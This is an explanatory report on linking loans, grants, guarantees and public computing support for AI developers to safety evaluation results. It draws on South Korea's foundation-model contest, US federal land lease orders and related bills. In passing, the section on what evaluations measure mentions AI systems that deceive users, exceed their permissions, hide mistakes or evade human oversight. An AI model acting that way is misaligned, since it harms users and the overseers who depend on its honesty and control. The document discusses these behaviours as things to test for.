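# Tying financing or subsidies for AI development to safety evaluation results

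## The parts of a financing scheme tied to safety evaluations

Evaluation-linked finance is any loan, grant, guarantee, bond or insurance policy whose terms depend on the results of safety evaluations, which are structured tests or audits of an AI system or its developer. Companies that build advanced AI raise very large sums from lenders, investors and governments, who already attach conditions to their money. Tying the price or supply of that money to evaluation results would require funders who want the link and scores informative enough to justify a change in terms.

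A short search of the web, news and research preprints in early December 2026 found no loan whose interest rate depends on AI safety results, though one may exist because most loan agreements are private. The closest approach in ordinary lending is legal advice published in March in National Law Review's *Lenders Beware* (2026). In it, lawyers at the firm Goulston & Storrs suggested that lenders to businesses built on AI consider requiring borrowers to maintain reasonable AI governance, internal controls and risk management policies. They also raised the idea of extra reporting on material model failures. None of these terms depends on a test score, and the lawyers did not expect them to become a uniform market standard soon. South Korea has gone further with public money by awarding computing support partly on test scores. Sustainability-linked loans already raise or lower interest rates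 according to environmental targets.

### Instrument, indicator, rule, evaluator, remedy

Any such scheme needs five parts: a financial instrument, an indicator, a rule that sets the financing terms based on the indicator, an evaluator, and a remedy for a bad or disputed result.

The instrument determines what there is to vary. The main possibilities are these:

- A margin is the part of a loan's interest rate that the lender adds to the market reference rate as payment for risk. A contract can raise it when the borrower misses a target (a step-up) and lower it when the borrower meets one (a step-down).
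- A covenant is a promise in a loan agreement whose breach gives the lender rights, up to demanding repayment. A developer could promise to keep a score above a floor.
- A tranche is one instalment of a grant or loan, which the funder releases when the recipient meets a condition, such as passing an evaluation.
- A guarantee is a third party's promise to pay if the borrower does not. The guarantor could charge more for it, or withdraw it, after a failed evaluation.
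- A coupon is the interest that a bond pays its holders, and it could rise by a fixed amount after a missed target.

Existing AI deals give an idea of how large the margins and sums could be. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, sought a $10 billion loan against its shares in OpenAI at about 425 basis points (4.25 percentage points) over the reference rate, or roughly 7.88% in all, The Next Web reported. The law firm Sidley describes how lenders could adapt to AI companies a covenant more common in property lending, under which the loan may never exceed 80% of the market value of the assets behind it. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the chip maker Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion at a data-centre campus in Ohio, payable if a tenant becomes insolvent or stops paying. An evaluation-linked contract would use a test result in place of the price,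 valuation or missed payment on which these terms depend.

Insurance policies and catastrophe bonds also need a trigger, the defined event that makes them pay out. The premium could depend on evaluation results while the trigger remained actual harm.

The indicator is the measured quantity on which the financial terms depend. It might be a percentage on a benchmark, a pass or fail against a threshold, or an auditor's grade. Both sides need to be able to explain why it stands for risk, and developers have done this poorly. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) judged that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. One reviewer added that the reasoning connecting a given test to the risk, with its limitations, was usually absent.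 The count is more than a year old, but the complaint applies to any indicator a lender might choose today. Two further hazards are score gaming, which is raising a measured score without a matching gain in safety, and drift, which is a change over time in what a score means because the test, the systems or the threats have changed.

The next part is the rule that links evaluation scores to financing terms. A threshold is simple to write into a contract, but chance can decide the result when a developer is near the limit. If a system's safeguards really fail against 4% of attacks and the contract allows 5%, a test of 200 independent attacks will still put the developer over the limit about 18% of the time. A sliding scale avoids the abrupt cutoff but rewards small differences that may be noise. Ranking applicants against each other avoids the need for an absolute standard, but the winner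 of a weak field may still be unsafe. Calibration means choosing among these forms and setting the numbers so that the link between scores and terms matches real differences in risk or gives an incentive of the intended size.

The evaluator could be the developer, a firm the developer hires, a government institute or the financier's own staff. Independence is harder to get than in most audits, because the developer controls access to the system and often knows most about it. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from the evaluation group METR has separate headings for qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources for those teams and independent external assessors. HCR Law's *Sustainability-Linked Loans And SMEs* (2026) explains that borrowers under sustainability-linked loans have to obtain independent external verification, and an AI loan would presumably need at least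 as much. The contract would also have to give the evaluator a right to test the system that customers actually use.

A remedy can be mild (time to fix the fault and retake the test) or severe (immediate repayment). Demanding repayment after a failed safety test may take money from the developer just when it needs that money to fix the fault, and a lender that foresees this will hesitate to act. Mondaq's *LMA Updates Draft Provisions For Sustainability-linked Loans* describes a milder last resort, in which lenders may remove a loan's sustainability-linked label without demanding repayment. For disputes, the parties could name a second evaluator in advance and agree which terms apply during the retest.

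### What an evaluation can measure

Safety evaluations measure four different things, and a financier who says only that a developer must "pass safety tests" has not specified which of them to test.

Evaluations of dangerous capability test whether a system could help someone do serious harm, for instance by building a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Evaluations of behaviour test whether a system left to work on its own tends to deceive its users, exceed its permissions or hide its mistakes. Central banks have begun to take an interest in how AI systems behave. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote in the November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that recent incidents had shown how difficult it is to align and control AI agents, both singly and in groups.

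A safeguard is a measure, such as refusal training, monitoring or access control, that stops a capable system from doing harm. Evaluators test safeguards by attacking them and counting how often the attacks succeed.

A risk management grade applies to a whole company. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the organisation SaferAI, assessed the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks and who is responsible for them. A grade like this should change more slowly than a score for one model, which suits a long loan. However, it covers only written commitments, so a company can earn a good grade for its framework and then not follow it.

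A low score for dangerous capability and a high score for safeguards are both reassuring, but the second is reassuring only while the safeguards stay in place. In a hypothetical example, system A has a 2% chance of being able to give a determined attacker real help, and it has no safeguards. System B has an 80% chance of being able to, but its safeguards fail only 2.5% of the time. If the two chances are independent, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.02 × 1 = 2% against A and 0.8 × 0.025 = 2% against B. If a thief copies both systems and removes the safeguards, the probability stays at 2% for A but rises to 80% for B. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England raised a similar concern in November about open-weight models, which anyone can download, because users can more easily disable or remove their safeguards.

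The favorable result for A lasts only until the developer trains a more capable successor, which is what the developer is in business to do. A lender that gave a discount for low capability would be paying the borrower to make a worse product, or to make the product look worse during the test.

It makes more sense to read the capability and safeguard scores together than separately. Many developers already promise something close to this. As METR describes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, their policies set capability thresholds, call for stronger security and deployment safeguards as a model approaches them, and set conditions for halting if those measures are not enough. A loan could copy this structure, so that a borrower whose model scores higher on capability needs a higher safeguard score to keep its terms. The model's behaviour would still need its own indicator,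 because a system that acts badly unprompted can do harm without any attacker.

### Charging for risk, changing conduct, screening applicants

Financiers could have three aims in making the link, and the same score may serve one of them well and another badly.

A financier may want to charge for the risk that it bears, starting with the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss in a year multiplied by its size. If a $1 billion loan has a 0.5% chance of default in a year, and the lender would then lose $400 million, the expected loss is $2 million a year, or 20 basis points. Suppose a failed safety evaluation raises the chance of default to 0.6%. The fair charge rises to 24 basis points, an increase no large developer would notice. Lenders need no special label for this kind of pricing. Mondaq's *Sustainability, Risk And Value In Mainstream Lending*, for example, treats any environmental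 factor that can reduce collateral value or raise borrowing costs as a credit issue. But the lender counts only its own losses, so it includes harm to the public only if that harm comes back to the borrower as lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

Bond investors are already charging some AI companies more to borrow because they worry about the cost of the AI build-out and its uncertain return, which have little to do with safety. In August 2026, bonds of the largest cloud companies maturing in 2035 yielded 1.05 percentage points more than ten-year US government debt, up from 0.44 a year earlier, according to Mint's *The AI bond bonanza could be a big problem*.

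To change the developer's conduct, the financial difference has to exceed the cost of the extra safety work, whether or not it matches anyone's expected loss. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical study of an AI provider and the firms that buy access to its model, compares the tools a regulator might use. In the paper's model, audits and fines raise safety investment at no extra cost to the regulator, but they cut profits from adopting AI and might slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but someone has to pay for them. A step-up works much like a fine and a step-down much like a subsidy, except that the lender pays for the step-down on a private loan. The lender has no obvious reason to do so beyond the small saving on expected loss and perhaps some gain in reputation. A government has a better reason to pay because it is responsible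 for harm to everyone else.

Screening uses safety evaluation results to decide who gets support. It suits resources that a funder has to ration, such as public computing time. The stakes for applicants are high because those that fail receive nothing. The funder has less leverage once it has paid, unless it pays in instalments and repeats the evaluation before each one.

The aims of these schemes can conflict when a developer is very profitable but has poor safeguards. A bank concerned only with its own risk would offer the developer a low interest rate, while a government trying to change its conduct would want to charge it more than any other borrower. A public funder screening applicants might reject it, but that would have little effect on a company with plenty of cash.

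### Who finances AI development

AI development is receiving very large amounts of financing in 2026, but much of the money comes from funders who cannot set safety terms or have little reason to.

The largest spenders are the hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which run the biggest data centres. They have paid for much of the build-out from their own cash, so no outside financier sets conditions on that money. But their free cash flow is now falling, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, while forecasts of their capital spending in 2028 rose from under $600 billion to over $1 trillion in about six months.

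Shareholders are covering some of the gap. Alphabet alone raised just under $85 billion in equity in the second quarter. For the smaller AI laboratories, equity from bigger companies matters most. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a November speech that hyperscalers and chip makers have put more than $100 billion into AI laboratories and cloud start-ups, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger 'Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales'*. Barr called the money critical for the firms that receive it, so these investors could insist on safety results. But they also sell computing power to those firms and earn more when the firms grow faster.

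Bonds are the biggest outside source of financing. Morningstar reported that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of them in 2026. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a wider Federal Reserve measure that covers all debt issues tied to advanced computing. That total had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Individual bondholders have little power over terms because there are many of them, most of the hyperscalers have very high credit ratings, and buyers have so far absorbed the new bonds easily. A safety-linked coupon would probably have to start with an issuer that wanted one.

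Banks and private credit funds (investment funds that lend directly to companies) are better placed to tie financing to safety evaluations because they negotiate deal by deal. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, utilities and the vehicles that finance them, according to Federal Reserve figures cited in Lichtenberg. Some lenders are reaching their limits. Crédit Agricole tried to sell part of a Hong Kong data-centre loan after hitting its cap for the sector, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *Hong Kong data centre loan sale shows banks limiting sector exposure*. Morgan Stanley analysts expect private credit to fund about $700 billion of data-centre spending from 2026 to 2028, according to The Tribune's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*. Business Standard's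 *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports the Bank of England's finding that some of these funds had become more selective about AI deals by November. Among private parties, a weaker borrower facing a selective lender is the most likely to accept a new kind of covenant.

Long-term AI debt is difficult to tie to safety results in practice. Most of it has paid for data-centre buildings and facilities, according to the Bank of England, and it tends to run for more than ten years. The borrower is often a property developer or a special-purpose company with no AI model to test. For a safety result to affect such a loan, the loan's terms would have to apply to the tenant through the lease and remain workable over many generations of models.

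States provide grants, computing time, land and guarantees. Their total contribution is hard to compare with the figures for bonds and loans because so much of it is in kind. States can also refuse an applicant for reasons unrelated to repayment.

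## South Korea's model competition: public computing support decided by scores

South Korea's government rations computing power among AI developers according to their scores in a contest, and safety tests count for a small part of each score. The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the Independent AI Foundation Model Project in June 2025 to produce homegrown foundation models, which are large AI systems trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The project aims for about 95% of the performance of the world's best systems, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks amid confusion over sovereign model*.

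### Five teams, with a cut every six months

In August 2025 the ministry picked five teams and turned down five others. The winning teams were led by LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage, Naver Cloud (part of the country's largest search company) and NC AI (part of a games company). The ministry planned to evaluate them every six months and drop one each time until two remained.

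Most of the support was in kind, The Asia Business Daily reported at the start of the competition. The ministry set aside 10 billion won to buy data for all the teams, 20 billion won for broadcast video and 2.8 billion won for each team to build its own datasets. It also agreed to pay the salaries and research costs of overseas researchers recruited by Upstage, the only team that had asked for help with staff. Upstage, NC AI and LG were to get either 512 of Nvidia's B200 processors or 1,024 of the older H100. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud got none in the first year because the ministry was leasing the other teams' processors from them.

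The main prize is now those processors: each team that survived the August 2026 round gets 1,000 B200s, at a rent of about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models*. This works much like a grant paid in instalments, except that a team earns the next instalment by beating other teams, not by meeting a fixed standard.

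### Round one, and a team that its score could not save

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. Ten outside experts had marked the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 experienced users, including heads of AI start-ups, had tried out websites that ran on the models. Digital Today gives the points available and the top scores:

| Part | Points | Top score | Team |
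|---|---|---|---|
| NIA benchmark | 10 | 9.2 | SK Telecom, LG |
| 13 common global benchmarks | 20 | 14.4 | LG |
| 5 benchmarks set against each team's target model | 10 | 10.0 | Upstage, LG |
| Outside experts | 35 | 31.6 | LG |
| Expert users | 25 | 25.0 | LG |

LG finished with 90.2 points, and the five teams averaged 79.7. The NIA benchmark belongs to the National Information Society Agency, a public body. In this round it covered mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability and safety. The agency worked with the Korea AI Safety Institute on reliability and safety.

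NC AI was eliminated after a low benchmark score, and Naver Cloud was eliminated even though its total score was among the top four. Naver had built its model with open-source encoders, the components that turn video and sound into numbers the model can process, and had kept the weights (the learned settings) that came with them. The encoders' licence allowed this, but The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* explains that the project's rules let teams borrow an open design only if they reset the weights and trained them again on their own data. Naver accepted the decision. The ministry defended the rule by arguing that training from scratch proves technical ability, that Korea must be able to run and improve the model without outside interference, and that developers should disclose what they borrow and respect its licence.

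The ministry had meant to drop only one team, so it invited new bids for a fourth place. Naver, NC, Kakao and the telecoms company KT declined to apply, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't starts process to pick 1 more contender for AI foundation model* (2026). Digital Today's *additional call for dokpamoh project receives applications* reports just two bids, from groups led by the start-ups Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs. Motif won the place.

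### Round two

For the second round, in August 2026, the ministry kept the division into 40, 35 and 25 points but changed much of what went into each part. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests of ability from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, replaced the global benchmarks of round one. The NIA benchmark rose from 10 points to 15. A panel of 185 members of the public joined the 49 expert users. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, reports every team's marks, from which the last column here follows:

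| Part | Points | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 4.1 |
| NIA benchmark | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| Outside experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 | 2.4 |
| Expert users | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| Public panel | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 | 4.8 |

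Motif had by far the best result on the global index but finished last. It trailed SK Telecom by 5.0 points on the two user panels combined, the largest gap in any of the three main parts.

### How weight and spread decide influence

A team's total is the sum, over all the parts, of the points available multiplied by the share of them that the team earns. The difference between two teams is therefore the sum of each part's weight multiplied by the difference in the shares they earned:

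difference in totals = Σ weight × (share earned by team A − share earned by team B)

Even a heavily weighted part of the score has no effect on the ranking if every team earns the same share of it, so a part with a small weight can decide the result if the teams' scores on it differ widely.

LG beat Motif by 3.2 points for the last place in round three and the processors that came with it. Motif scored 4.1 points higher on the global index, but LG led by 0.1 on the NIA benchmark, 2.4 with the experts, 2.9 with the expert users and 1.9 with the public panel. The NIA benchmark therefore added much less to LG's score advantage than the public panel did, even though it carried 15% of the available points and the panel only 10%.

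The formula for converting raw scores into contest points also matters. The ministry took a quarter of each team's index score, so Motif's lead over LG shrank from about 16 index points to about 4 contest points. Kim (2026) criticised this in *National AI Team Fails at ‘Point Allocation Design’*, asking whether the project was meant to find the strongest model or the one that people find most useful today. The best model in the world at the time scored 63 on the index, which would have earned fewer than 16 of the 25 points, so no team could have won the remaining points.

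If the ministry had instead given the leader on the index all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, Motif would have earned 25.0, Upstage 19.7, SK Telecom 18.5 and LG 16.4. With the official weights and all other marks unchanged, SK Telecom would have finished on 80.3, Upstage on 80.2, Motif on 78.9 and LG on 77.6. LG, rather than Motif, would have lost its place.

### Why safety could hardly have affected the result

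Press accounts of the scores give no separate weight for safety, so these estimates assume that every area of the NIA benchmark counted equally. In round one the benchmark was worth 10 points out of 100 and had five areas, so safety would be worth 2 points. In round two it was worth 15 points and the ministry listed seven areas (mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions), so safety would be worth about 2.1. Kim's account of the full scores lists eight areas, with "social safety" separate from safety, so the two together would be worth 3.75 points.

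The actual weights were probably unequal, because Upstage had a higher raw total than SK Telecom on the NIA benchmark (732.4 against 728.7) but a lower converted score (13.3 against 13.4). Converting the raw totals directly would have kept Upstage ahead.

A better safety result could not have moved Motif ahead of LG, whatever the weights were. Full marks on the entire NIA benchmark would have added 2.3 points to Motif's score, bringing it to 68.1, below LG's 69.0. LG could hardly have lost its place through a worse safety result either. With seven equally weighted areas, it would have stayed ahead even with a zero on safety. With eight, it would have had to score close to zero on both safety areas to fall behind Motif, and safety was one of its better areas.

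Ordinary differences between developers would count for far less than that. If safety had a weight of 2 points, a team that earned 95% of the safety marks would gain only 0.2 points over a team that earned 85%. For the same 10-percentage-point difference to outweigh the 3.2 points between LG and Motif, safety would need a weight of about 32 in 100. A developer deciding how to spend its next month of work would not put safety first for 0.2 points when the users' marks differed by 5.0.

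The low spread may mean that the four models were about equally safe, or that the tests were too easy to separate them, since every team earned between 85% and 89% of the NIA marks. The reports describe the area only as "safety", which could mean anything from polite refusals to resistance against skilled attackers. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* includes help with chemical or biological weapons and systems that evade human oversight among the institute's concerns. The institute took part in the first round, but this does not establish that the contest tested for either.

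Safety may also have counted through the experts' judgement. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that LG won credit for its attention to safe and trustworthy AI. But the experts scored development strategy and technology (10 points), achievements and plans (10), and wider effects and contribution (15), so any credit for safety was part of those scores, and competitors could not see how much it was worth.

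### Disputes over who set the rules and who saw the scores

Before each round, the ministry negotiated the evaluation criteria and method with the competing teams, and it says none of them objected to the final version for round two. It defends changing the rules between rounds by saying that the project chases a "moving target", because AI changes so fast that goals set six months earlier are out of date. Negotiating the criteria and changing them between rounds are reasonable in a programme meant to help companies grow. They would cause problems in a loan priced according to risk, because a borrower that expected to do badly on a safety test could bargain beforehand for the test to count for less.

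Changes in the scoring method can also change the rankings. LG led every part of round one, including the benchmarks, but came last of the four on the global index in round two. The new test was not the only cause, since LG's rivals had released new models in the meantime. The ministry also raised the points experts could award for wider effects and contribution from 10 to 15, in response to calls for more weight on independence and practical use.

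The next round may bring another change. *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야* (서, 2026) reports industry claims that a US data company offered contestants training material that would raise their scores on particular benchmarks. *Motif Ranks First in 'AA' Category in Dokpamo's Second Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) reports that Motif acknowledged buying data related to the global index but denied cramming for it. The ministry said Artificial Analysis had found no sign of systematic memorisation. Critics replied that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers and cannot tell from them how the developer trained it. Two of the three remaining teams have since talked of changing the weights for round three, and one of them wants benchmarks to count for less. All three scored lower than Motif on the index, so although they have an argument for that change, they also stand to benefit from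 it.

Motif itself complained that the users might have known which company made each model, and that a famous name might have raised its larger rivals' scores. It also asked to see the detailed results. On 18 August the ministry had named the three remaining teams and given only averages and gaps for each part. It added the top scores on 20 August and released the full results on 27 August, after Motif asked and the other teams agreed.

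Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* reports that the ministry withheld the full scores because, in its view, publishing the leaders in round one had given them more recognition than their scores deserved and risked stigmatizing the rest. Stigma is a fair worry for a start-up seeking customers or investors, but the partial figures left outsiders unable to check the result. From the average of 13.05 and the top score of 13.4 on the NIA benchmark, a reader could work out only that the teams differed by at most 1.4 points. The actual gap was half that, and only the full release showed that the benchmark had barely affected the result.

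### After the August round

The ministry had doubts about the contest well before the August result. In May and June it asked about ten experts from major AI companies whether the approach was sufficient, and in July science minister Bae Kyung-hoon proposed a separate programme for more advanced models, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. When it announced the August result, the ministry said it was considering a restructuring. Motif had the best Korean score on the global index, 47, but meeting the 95% target would have required more than 57. Bae also said in August that the evaluation system lagged behind global standards, and by late September there were reports that the ministry might cancel the final round, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026).

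In October the ministry settled on two programmes. The existing contest will continue with a focus on industrial use, and two finalists will be chosen from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage in a third evaluation in February 2027. The government also plans a new programme for frontier models, those near the limit of what AI can do, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion won of this would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion won would go on training data. Private investors would have to match the state's contribution.

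Officials say that companies and experts had told them to concentrate resources on fewer developers, because dividing processors among several would never close the gap. Second vice minister Ryu Je-myung also argued that nobody could have predicted how fast AI would advance in 2026. When confused participants complained, he pointed out that the guidelines had always allowed the government to adjust or suspend support. That discretion weakens the incentive, because a company will not spend much on raising its score if the funder may change both the test and the reward before granting it.

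The new money would be equity, subject to a financial review by the state-owned Korea Development Bank, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*. In early October the ministry had not yet set the selection criteria. A state can keep asking for safety results for as long as it holds shares, rather than waiting for the next round as it must when it lends out processors.

LG has meanwhile worked on the part where it was weakest. 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*, reports that LG opened free access to a new version of its model in November and said performance across 24 measures had risen by more than 70% in eight weeks. The new version supports two languages, down from ten. LG might have improved the model anyway, but the timing suggests that developers respond quickly to whatever a funder scores.

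The index's scale has also changed. SK Telecom's A.X-K2 scored 35 on the global index in August but stood at 9 on 2 December, according to ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. Artificial Analysis had introduced a new version of the index. If a loan agreement had required a score of at least 30 without specifying the version, the company would have been in breach.

### Pass marks, and computing support in Japan

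Naver Cloud scored well enough to stay in the competition but was removed under a minimum condition that carried no points. The safety tests, which counted toward the score, removed no team. A government that wants safety results to affect who gets support can do far more by setting a minimum standard than by making those results a small share of the total score. A minimum standard also works when applicants' scores are close, because it doesn't depend on the differences between them. Its weakness is that someone has to decide how high to set it, and it has no effect if it is set too low.

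The same ministry already uses a pass mark for two groups it funds to build AI models for medicine and biology. Each needed at least 70 points in an interim evaluation to continue, and both scored above 80 and went on to the next phase, Digital Today reports. Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, has proposed a similar approach for the main contest, in which the ministry could use an outside index as a pass or fail test or give it a weight of no more than 20% to 30%. He worries that a larger weight would direct the national budget towards success on a foreign leaderboard, according to 서 (2026) in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*.

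Japan also allocates public computing by competition. Its economy ministry launched GENIAC in February 2024 to help companies and research groups build Japanese-language and specialist models. Applicants chosen in each selection round get access to processors, technical support and money for part of their computing, data and development costs. The programme includes evaluation, and OECD's *GENIAC* (2026) describes it as a complement to the work of Japan's AI Safety Institute, but lists no safety score that applicants must reach.

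## Conditions without scores: US federal land leases and a data-centre loan

In January 2025 the US government planned to make safety evaluation a condition of leasing federal land, though it has never ranked AI developers by test scores as South Korea does. On 14 January President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each that they could lease to companies for frontier data centres, meaning those able to produce models about as good as the best at the time.

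### Leases that required taking part in evaluations

Section 4(h)(v) would have required any company that owned or operated a frontier data centre on one of these sites to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, part of the government's standards agency, NIST. The memorandum would have provided for joint research and evaluations to assess national security and other significant risks from any models developed, run or stored at the site.

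Companies had to take part in evaluations but did not have to pass them. The order named no tests, set no threshold and attached no consequence to a bad result, so a developer whose model did badly would have kept its site. The government would still have learned something about the danger. Memoranda of understanding usually record intentions rather than enforceable duties, so the amount of testing would have depended on what the institute could negotiate.

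Section 4(g)(iv) also listed an applicant's safety and security measures, and its ability to carry them out, among sixteen criteria for choosing lessees. The criteria had no weights, and the two departments could disregard any that they thought did not serve national security or the public interest, so an applicant could not have worked out how much its chances would improve with better safeguards.

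Other conditions were firmer. Section 4(h)(iv) required lessees to follow technical standards for protecting everything at the site, including model weights, and the order called for regulations with penalties to protect the computing hardware. Lessees also had to obtain enough new clean power to match the data centre's electricity use hour by hour. Inspectors can check security and power use against a standard, but the government had no comparable standard for model safety.

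The order offered no subsidy. Lessees would have paid fair market value for the land and the costs of environmental reviews, transmission lines and eventual decommissioning. They could have gained access to suitable land and a quicker start, since the order's targets were for construction to begin by January 2026 and full operation by the end of 2027. A company that could build as quickly on private land would have lost little by refusing the evaluation agreement.

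### Revocation, and the leases that followed

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 through section 4 of Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The White House's stated objection, in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), was to the old order's diversity and climate requirements. The revocation also removed the evaluation agreement, apparently without any public argument about its merits.

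Trump's new order also opened federal land to data centres. Unlike Biden's order, which offered no money, it directed the Commerce Department to start a programme of financial support, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives. A project can qualify if it commits at least $500 million in capital spending, adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, protects national security or is designated by a cabinet secretary. Nothing in the order concerns the evaluation of models, which Biden's order had called for.

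The Department of Energy then chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. It invited proposals for them in September and October 2025, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Because the invitations came after the revocation, the evaluation agreement probably never bound anyone on the department's land. McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* that the department expected projects at the Idaho site to be viable without direct government funding.

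The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), for the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, sets general lease terms much like any landlord's. The lessee takes the land as it is, pays to prepare it, carries insurance and needs written approval for any sublease. The department may refuse approval for any justifiable reason, so a future administration could ask about a tenant's safety evaluations before approving the sublease.

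### OpenAI's request for public support

Three months after the revocation, OpenAI asked the government for financial help to build AI infrastructure. In a letter of 27 October 2025 to the White House science office, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. He also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand production of materials and grid equipment.

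In the same letter, Lehane asked the government to encourage companies to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. He suggested that companies that did so could be exempt from state laws on the safety and security of frontier models. He proposed both public money and an incentive for testing, but did not suggest making the money depend on the testing.

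On 5 November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that the government could provide a "backstop", or guarantee, that would make it possible to finance data-centre chips. After a public outcry, chief executive Sam Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout at about the same time, and unnamed officials said no backstop was under consideration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

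In a letter of 18 November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Sacks and the head of the science office what guarantees, tax credits or other support they planned to give AI companies (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Sacks had not replied by 28 January 2026, when she wrote to Altman (Warren, 2026). She pointed out that Altman had declined guarantees for OpenAI's data centres but not for the industry as a whole. She also asked him about OpenAI's finances, its talks with officials and whether it would share any gains with taxpayers.

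Nobody in this exchange proposed safety conditions. The argument was about whether the public should bear the risk, and some critics would reject support on any terms. *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* (AI Now Institute), for example, urges the government to make clear that it will not tolerate a bailout. It also lists help the industry already receives, including federal backing for a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres.

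A guarantee would have given the government strong leverage, however. Warren asked Altman how much guarantees would cut OpenAI's interest costs. A government would need that figure to decide how much safety work it could ask for in return. Warren reported that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it. If a guarantee lowered the interest rate on all that debt by one percentage point, it would save about $1 billion a year, enough to pay for a great deal of testing. But most of the saving would go first to the partners, since they are the borrowers.

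### Bills that test models and bills that condition money

Members of Congress have since proposed conditions on public support for AI and safety tests for AI models, but have mostly kept the two separate. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), a set of bills from Senator Mark Warner, contains both kinds of proposal.

One of Warner's bills would take bonus depreciation away from AI data centres that don't reach one of the top two levels of LEED, a green-building rating. Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable income at once instead of over several years. The bill resembles evaluation-linked finance because money depends on meeting a threshold set by an outside assessor, but the assessor rates the building rather than the safety of an AI system.

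If a company buys $1 billion of equipment and pays tax at 21%, deducting the full cost immediately would be worth about $29 million more to it than deducting the cost in five equal yearly parts starting now, assuming 8% interest. A tax condition also applies to companies that build with their own cash.

Another of the bills, the SAFE AI Act, would have NIST create tests for whether a model can generate child sexual abuse images or intimate images of people without their consent. Federal agencies could not acquire a model that had failed the tests or never taken them, and would have to remove such models from their systems. The developer would have to pass the tests, whereas Biden's order only required it to take part in testing. A developer that didn't pass would lose the federal government as a customer rather than a loan or a grant, and the tests would cover only one kind of harm.

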